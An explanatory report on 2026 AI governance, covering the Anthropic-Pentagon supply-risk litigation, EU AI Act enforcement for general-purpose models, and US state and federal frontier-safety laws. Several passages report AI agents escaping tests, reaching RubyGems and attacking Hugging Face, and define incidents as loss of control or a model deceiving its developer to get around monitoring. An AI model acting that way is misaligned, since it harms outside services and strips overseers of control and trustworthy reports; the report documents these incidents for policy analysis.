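Both laws require officials to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the department plainly had such an option because it could decline to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

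The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets a president require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence. Hegseth excluded Anthropic instead, so neither court had to decide whether the act can force a developer to supply a model on terms it rejects. Lin pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because using the act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation meant that the company endangered it.

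### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures within weeks and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against it for criticising them. The officials had attacked the company's politics and "arrogance" the day after Amodei's public refusal, and Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was hostile in the press.

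Lin also found that the department had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its own model. Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers had conceded that contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

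The 2018 law sends challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April its judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. In September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges upheld the exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned roughly as follows:

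1. The law covers the risk that anyone, for any motive, will manipulate a product in a way that disrupts its use.
2. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks.
3. Claude had refused government requests before, and the dispute over the January operation left the department unsure whether it would work when needed.
4. The department could therefore reasonably treat Claude as a risk, even though Anthropic had what Katsas called "noble intentions".

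He rejected the free-speech claim because he thought the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its opinions. The majority accepted that the department had skipped steps the law requires before an exclusion but considered the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, believing that the 2018 law also requires malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

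The third step is the weakest. The refusals that government lawyers cited most in California occurred when a public health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery. The remaining possibility was that Anthropic would train a later version to refuse military tasks. The department does depend on Anthropic not to do this, because it can't easily tell what training has done to a model. But it can test each version before using it, and it would have the same problem with any other developer. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

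### The position in December 2026

Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department planned to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers' models by October. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

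The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. In three major cases since 2018, the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The exclusion remains in effect until the court reverses the ruling in this case.

Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic despite the dispute. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Department of Defense, began using the Mythos model in April. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that by 1 December approved cybersecurity teams in the American public sector could use a newer version through Amazon's government cloud. This makes it harder to believe that the government as a whole considers the company a serious danger.

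### Who should decide

The department argues that elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws and controls the budget, and courts hear challenges, but nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected officials to call for permission whenever they needed an exception, which could be disastrous in combat.

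Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses. The radio station WFMD reported that a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. If so, officials did not need either use and were defending a principle.

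However, "lawful" includes everything that Congress has not forbidden, even if legislators never considered it. Anthropic bases its argument about surveillance on this gap. Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible in ways "existing law was not written to address". For example, agencies can buy some personal data without a warrant. Analysts could never read all of it, but an AI system could combine it into a profile of nearly every citizen.

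Anthropic's argument about weapons was technical. It believed its own tests gave it good reason to think that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

Anthropic's weapons argument would no longer apply if a later model became reliable enough, but its surveillance argument would become stronger, because a better model would also make surveillance more effective. Its position on surveillance was therefore a political judgement about how much power a state should have. The company has no special right to make that judgement for the country, but it has a much stronger claim to decide what it will sell.

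Congress could settle the matter by writing the limits into law. A contract for "all lawful uses" would then exclude whatever Congress had forbidden, and the limits would bind the department whichever company it bought from. OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses and says companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

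Legislation would probably be slow, and a president who wanted to avoid restrictions could veto it. Congress would also struggle to check whether the department complied, since much of the work is classified. In the meantime, someone still has to decide how the military uses AI, and a supplier's refusal may be one of the few limits available.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In July it said in published principles that its defence contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, or making high-stakes automated decisions. On paper, these limits are at least as broad as the two that Anthropic refused to give up.

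Whether OpenAI's limits differ in substance from Anthropic's depends on who interprets them. Hegseth's January order required every AI contract to allow "any lawful use", which is hard to reconcile with a ban on anything the law permits. OpenAI's limits may therefore add little to what law and department policy already forbid. If so, the department could analyse purchased data on millions of Americans without breaching the contract, provided it decided that this was lawful and not "mass surveillance". Anthropic wanted its limits to apply even where no law prohibited the use. In a leaked memo that a news site published in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not impartial.

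It is also possible that the terms are much the same and the department objected mainly to Anthropic defending them in public. That would fit Lin's finding of retaliation better than Katsas's view that the contract term was the real cause.

### What each could do to the other

Anthropic could withhold its product, but the department could still buy from other developers for the uses Anthropic objected to. Withholding AI would restrain the state only if every capable developer did it. That is conceivable because there are few of them, and some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But a handful of executives would then be setting limits on American military power, which is what the department objects to.

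The government could do far more damage to Anthropic than cancelling its contract would. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of the 2025 agreement. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic still didn't give in, and on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A supplier with fewer other customers might well have accepted Hegseth's terms in February.

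Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that companies can't promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department dislikes could lead to exclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Most leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so Katsas's reasoning could apply to nearly all of them. A future secretary would still have to justify each exclusion in writing, but this ruling suggests that judges would accept a fairly thin justification.

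Neither side's victory would amount to broad governance. If Anthropic prevailed, a private company would decide which military uses were too dangerous, and if the department did, a secretary appointed by the president would decide. In either case, Congress would not vote on surveillance or autonomous weapons, and foreigners living where the weapons might be used would have no say. The lawsuits let outsiders present their views, including 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. But the courts could rule only on whether officials had followed the law, so they could not decide whether machines should choose targets.

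### The four questions

Anthropic wrote the original usage terms, and the department wrote the clause meant to replace them. Congress wrote the two exclusion laws, but neither sets a rule for the disputed uses.

The department checks its own use of AI models. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude. Courts reviewed the exclusion, but they don't supervise military operations.

The department can compel contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their work for it. Anthropic can refuse to sign a new contract and can ask a court to stop officials who exceed their powers, but it can't make the department accept its limits.

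Americans have some formal power over the department's rules but none over Anthropic's terms, which the company's leaders can change whenever they like. Voters can replace the president, the president can replace the secretary, and Congress can rewrite the exclusion laws or ban the disputed uses.

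## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act went through a legislature, unlike the usage terms that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over. The European Parliament passed it by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and the member states' governments approved it that May. The Act bans a few uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which companies can adapt to many products.

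The European Commission, the EU's executive, left general-purpose models out of its first proposal in 2021. Parliament asked for rules on them after ChatGPT appeared, while France, Germany and Italy wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The compromise put a short list of duties into law and left the details to a code of practice. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

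### Which models count

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks competently. As a rough guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its developer used more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train it.

The heaviest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. To estimate the number, engineers multiply a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers in it) by the tokens in its training data, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

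6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

That is almost four times the threshold. At a realistic rate of 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

Training operations are easy to count before anyone has tested a model, but they are a poor measure of danger. Better training methods can make a small model as capable as an older large one. A developer can therefore argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can prompt a designation by issuing an alert if a simple majority agrees, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can also change the threshold unless Parliament or the member states object.

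Developers who publish a model's weights are exempt from some paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What developers must do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also:

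- evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

These duties resemble the companies' own safety frameworks, but a company can't drop them when a rival does. The Act doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, set their own criteria and promise to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Anthropic has signed, so it is still subject to a promise much like the pledge to pause that it removed from its own policy in February 2026. The Commission can challenge Anthropic's definition of acceptable risk.

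### From a question to a fine

Only the Commission can enforce the model rules, and its AI Office does the work. A full case would have four stages:

1. **Information.** The Office asks the developer for documents and explanations. It can send a simple request or issue a formal decision, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes.
2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to test it. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out the procedure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.
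3. **Corrective order.** The Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. It may first negotiate and accept binding commitments instead.
4. **Fine.** The developer sees the Commission's file and can answer its preliminary findings. If the Commission then imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

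A case can skip stages, because the Commission can also fine a developer for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports. Three per cent exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported revenue of $402.8 billion for 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group, as it does in competition cases, the maximum for a decision in 2026 would be

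0.03 × $402.8 billion ≈ $12.1 billion.

Whether that would deter Google depends on how likely it thinks the fine is. If releasing a model early would earn Google $1 billion, the expected cost of even the maximum fine would exceed that gain only if Google put the chance of paying it above about 8%. The threat is weaker still for a new developer with little revenue, whose maximum fine would be €15 million, far less than a leading model can cost to train.

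### How the Code of Practice came about

The Code was an unusually open attempt to write technical rules for AI. From September 2024, almost 1,000 people and organisations took part, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text in four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who led the group on companies' internal governance. The chairs and vice-chairs published three drafts for comment and finished on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

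The list of risks that every company must assess became shorter during drafting. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third moved it to a list that companies could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this change narrowed a law they had passed, and called it undemocratic. The final text names four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Companies must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over these.

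External testing remained in the Code, but a company can skip it if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that developers had too much influence over the Code. Developers attended special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants joined large online meetings where they typed questions and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. Developers would have to carry out the rules, which was some reason to consult them more closely. Several developers still complained that the Code was too demanding, and the American government urged the EU to abandon it.

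| Position in August 2025 | Companies | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Signed all of it | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others | Google warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe |
| Signed only the chapter on safety and security | xAI | It called the copyright rules an overreach |
| Refused | Meta | It said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act |
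| Absent from the first list | Alibaba, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers | They gave no public reason |

A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. The Code therefore gave the public more influence than Anthropic's and OpenAI's consultations, in which each company decided which answers to use. But participants in the drafting had no vote, and the chairs needed large developers to sign for the Code to be useful. Those developers could use the threat of walking away as leverage, which a disability charity could not.

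### Enforcement since August 2026

By early December 2026, the Commission had issued no fines or corrective orders under the rules for general-purpose models. It had not opened formal proceedings against a developer either, although it was reportedly about to.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor models after release, and some also covered copyright. Mätzler, whose law firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information". The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had announced in June that answering such requests would become mandatory. The Commission separately pressed developers that had not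 published summaries of their training data.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before disclosing them publicly, Financial Express reported (*Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*). But the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The missing report isn't necessarily a breach, because the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

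In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, as summarised in Constantin, *AI must remain under human direction*, 2026). Virkkunen said in November that companies had replied to the first requests and that the Office was analysing the replies. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some of the incidents from the press, and said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI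 Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

Four months is little time for a regulator to build a case that must survive in court, but AI can advance a lot in that time, as Astra's quick release showed.

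The AI Office is also small. In June it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission announced 38 more at the end of July, but The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* later put the total at around 125, so the counts probably include different people. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says the Office needs more staff, political backing and independence within the Commission. In an open letter described by Uuk, civil society groups and researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves.

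### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The summer's incidents happened during tests, so OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act didn't apply.

The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a narrower account, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

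The official's view is convenient, but the Act's text offers little support for it. The Act describes real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape hardly fits that. The Commission may do better to argue that a developer must control a model's risks throughout development if it later sells the model in Europe. Careless containment during a test could then count as a failure to assess risk. This argument would be strongest for a model already on sale at the time of the incident, and weakest for one the developer never sold in Europe. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around putting things on the market.

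Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament believe the current rules don't cover testing. If EU courts agree, the Commission will have no power over some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development until Parliament and the member states amend the Act. The four members also regret that the Commission shelved a separate law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation.

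### What the 2026 amendments delayed

The EU has already amended the Act once, mainly to give companies more time. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, according to The National Law Review. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices were delayed from August 2027 to August 2028.

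In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would have included the model rules. Trade groups for American technology companies and some European politicians also wanted more time. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. More than 120 civil society groups opposed the wider package of changes to digital law as a rollback of fundamental rights.

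Enforcement of the model rules began on schedule, but the rules for high-risk systems were delayed. People whose job or loan applications might be evaluated by an AI system lost the most from the delay. For example, some organisations will have to assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights before they use it, but this duty won't apply until December 2027.

The amendments also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of turnover. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

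### Rules for models and machines that Europe doesn't own

The EU has legal authority over any model sold in its market, but American companies own most of the leading models and the data centres they run on. By the estimates given earlier, about 82% of AI compute is in the United States or China, which leaves at most 18% for Europe and everywhere else.

This dependence has already delayed the regulator. The EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, but a company might then have to choose between disobeying the Commission and breaking American law. The Commission can fine a company for refusing, but it still wouldn't have tested the model.

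Withdrawing a model from the market would also hurt Europeans. Tran (2026) notes in *Who Can Change Course?* that a government can have full legal authority over an essential service and still have no practical way to change its cloud provider without disrupting the service. Choosing another model may not help much if, as Marciniak points out, it runs on the same company's cloud. The Commission may therefore hesitate to use its strongest power against the most widely used models, which could do the most damage.

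The American government could retaliate too. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic could raise tensions further.

The EU has some power of its own. Its market has about 450 million people, and few developers would want to lose it. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, is in the Netherlands, but withholding its machines would harm chipmakers everywhere and wouldn't shut down existing data centres. Competition cases and public computing projects might reduce Europe's dependence in time, but neither would help much with a case against a developer in 2027.

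### Whether companies changed their conduct

Companies sometimes follow EU rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. The effect is plausible for safety work during training, since a developer usually trains a model once and sells it worldwide. It is less likely for features and release dates, which a company can easily vary by country.

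There is some evidence of worldwide change. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, two months after the Code listed it as a risk to assess. But leading companies had published frameworks before the Code, and some American states now also require them, so it's hard to tell how much the EU contributed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's early warnings to the Commission are better evidence, because the Act requires developers to report serious incidents. No clear case has emerged of the Act making a developer stop or delay a dangerous model. OpenAI paused some training two weeks after the Commission gained its powers, but the Commission hadn't ordered it to.

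Other companies have applied different rules in different places. In January 2026 X, the social network owned by xAI, blocked its Grok chatbot from making images of real people in revealing clothes, but only where such images were illegal. This was before the EU's ban, and several governments had been pressing X to act.

Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gave people and companies based in the EU no right to use the models directly, although they could use other companies' products that contained them. When Meta withheld an earlier model from the EU in 2024, it blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation, but its main dispute then was over data protection. OpenAI's video generator Sora also reached the EU more than two months after its American release. Both cases began before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied, and neither shows that those rules kept a product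 out of Europe.

### The four questions

The elected European Parliament and the member states' governments wrote the Act, starting from the Commission's proposal. Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting almost 1,000 participants. Developers still write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

Developers test their own models, usually with some outside help, and the AI Office can check their work or have independent experts test a model. The Scientific Panel can demand attention to a risk, and the Advisory Forum has 174 members from companies, universities and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*. Employees can report violations confidentially.

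The Commission can compel a developer to comply, subject to review by the Court of Justice, but it has not yet used its power to order changes or impose fines. People harmed by a model can complain to the AI Office but can't make it open a case.

Parliament and the member states can change the Act if the Commission proposes an amendment. EU citizens elect Parliament, which can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. People outside the EU have no vote on the Act, even if it changes the models they use.

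## American state laws and the fight over a federal standard

The United States has no national counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, and the White House accord is voluntary, so the binding rules for frontier developers come mainly from the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws since 2025. The Trump administration and much of the industry want a single federal standard to replace these laws. The leading bill in the House of Representatives would have replaced them, but one of its two authors is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive.

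### What the states require

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of such models above the same revenue | Large frontier developers |
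| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, register with the state, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Similar duties, and an independent audit every year |
| Who enforces | The attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | The attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations | The attorney general |
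| From when | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits from 2028 |

These laws make companies' own safety frameworks legally binding, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its framework. But developers still decide most of what their frameworks contain. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause nearly two months after SB 53 took effect. The law allows such a change if the company publishes the new version and gives its reasons.

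The fines are small. One million dollars is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to California's main duties, and a far smaller share of the leading developers' revenue. Bad publicity probably deters companies more. California and New York don't require anyone outside the company to check whether it follows its framework, so the Illinois audit is the biggest addition of the three.

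### Private verifiers with a public licence

Few state agencies could hire enough experts to judge a frontier developer's safety work. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way around this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their scheme works roughly like this:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
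2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods would achieve the outcome.
3. Every developer must hire one of these regulators and follow its requirements.
4. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any whose clients miss the target.

Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, a risk that also applies to the accord's auditors. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products and many risky bonds got top ratings. The threat of losing a licence should stop regulators from being too lenient, but only if the government can tell when one is failing. That is hard when disasters are rare. If lax supervision raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years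 without one, in which case the lax regulator would look as good as a strict one.

California's SB 813, enacted in 2026, kept the idea of state-approved private verifiers. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in 2025, it made certification voluntary and offered certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Hadfield and Clark would have required developers to hire a regulator. Such a reward for certification may attract careful companies, but careless ones can choose not to apply.

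AB 1405, passed the same year, set out to have AI auditors enrol with the state and to give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor, which matters more as laws begin to rely on audits.

### Attempts to override the states

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. The first attempt to do this for AI was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House put into a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. Supporters then tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

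President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge the states' AI laws. It also denied part of the money in a federal broadband programme to any state whose AI laws were "onerous", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pointed out at the time that an executive order can't itself cancel a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

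The White House also lobbied state legislators directly. In February 2026 it wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its author, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican like the president. In June he defeated a sitting state senator in the primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

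In a legislative framework published on 20 March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

Colorado's 2024 AI Act aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before a ruling in either case, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they were not the only cause. Colorado had already postponed the 2024 act, and Polis had expressed doubts about it when he signed it.

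On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A court would have to decide who is right, and by late November no court had ruled on the commission's theory or on any challenge from the Justice Department's task force.

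### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have come closest to a federal law. On 4 June they released a 269-page draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court". Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills and introduced the part on frontier safety on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

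The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was well above the EU's threshold but would fall below the American one.

The bill sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier also have the duties listed for the tiers above it in the table.

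| Tier | Revenue and AI spending | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None required | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly compliance auditor, and report on risks from internal use of models |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the safeguards are adequate |

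A developer must meet both tests to enter a higher tier. A developer that spent $20 billion on a model, used it only internally and earned almost nothing would therefore need neither a published safety framework nor an auditor. The bill also lets the Commerce Department official in charge raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law to cover smaller models if better methods made them just as dangerous.

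### Audits, incident reports and emergency orders

The bill requires two kinds of outside review. Each year, an auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. Each very large developer must also hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier reports to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and the company must publish the report and explain any redactions.

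These rules would fix several weaknesses in the White House accord. The government would license and supervise the verifiers, who would have to show their independence from the AI industry. Verifiers would judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate as well as whether they worked as intended. But the company would still choose and pay its verifier. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless an injured person, or the family of someone killed, can prove wilful misconduct. The main penalty for a lenient verifier would be losing its licence.

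The test for adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The model imagined earlier, with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, would seem to pass if it had more than $10 billion in expected benefits. The bill doesn't say whose benefits count, so the model could pass even if the developer's customers got all the benefits and other people bore the risk.

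King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the licensing scheme because verifiers can update their methods without waiting for Congress to amend technical standards. Some in the industry objected to a similar scheme in the June draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime".

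Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. Such incidents include loss of control of a model, theft of its weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If OpenAI's agents counted as out of control when they attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July, three days after it linked them to the attack. The reports would be confidential, and Congress would get only anonymised yearly summaries.

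Violating the reporting or audit rules could cost up to $1 million a day. A year-long violation could cost up to $365 million, about 3% of the maximum EU fine for Google calculated earlier.

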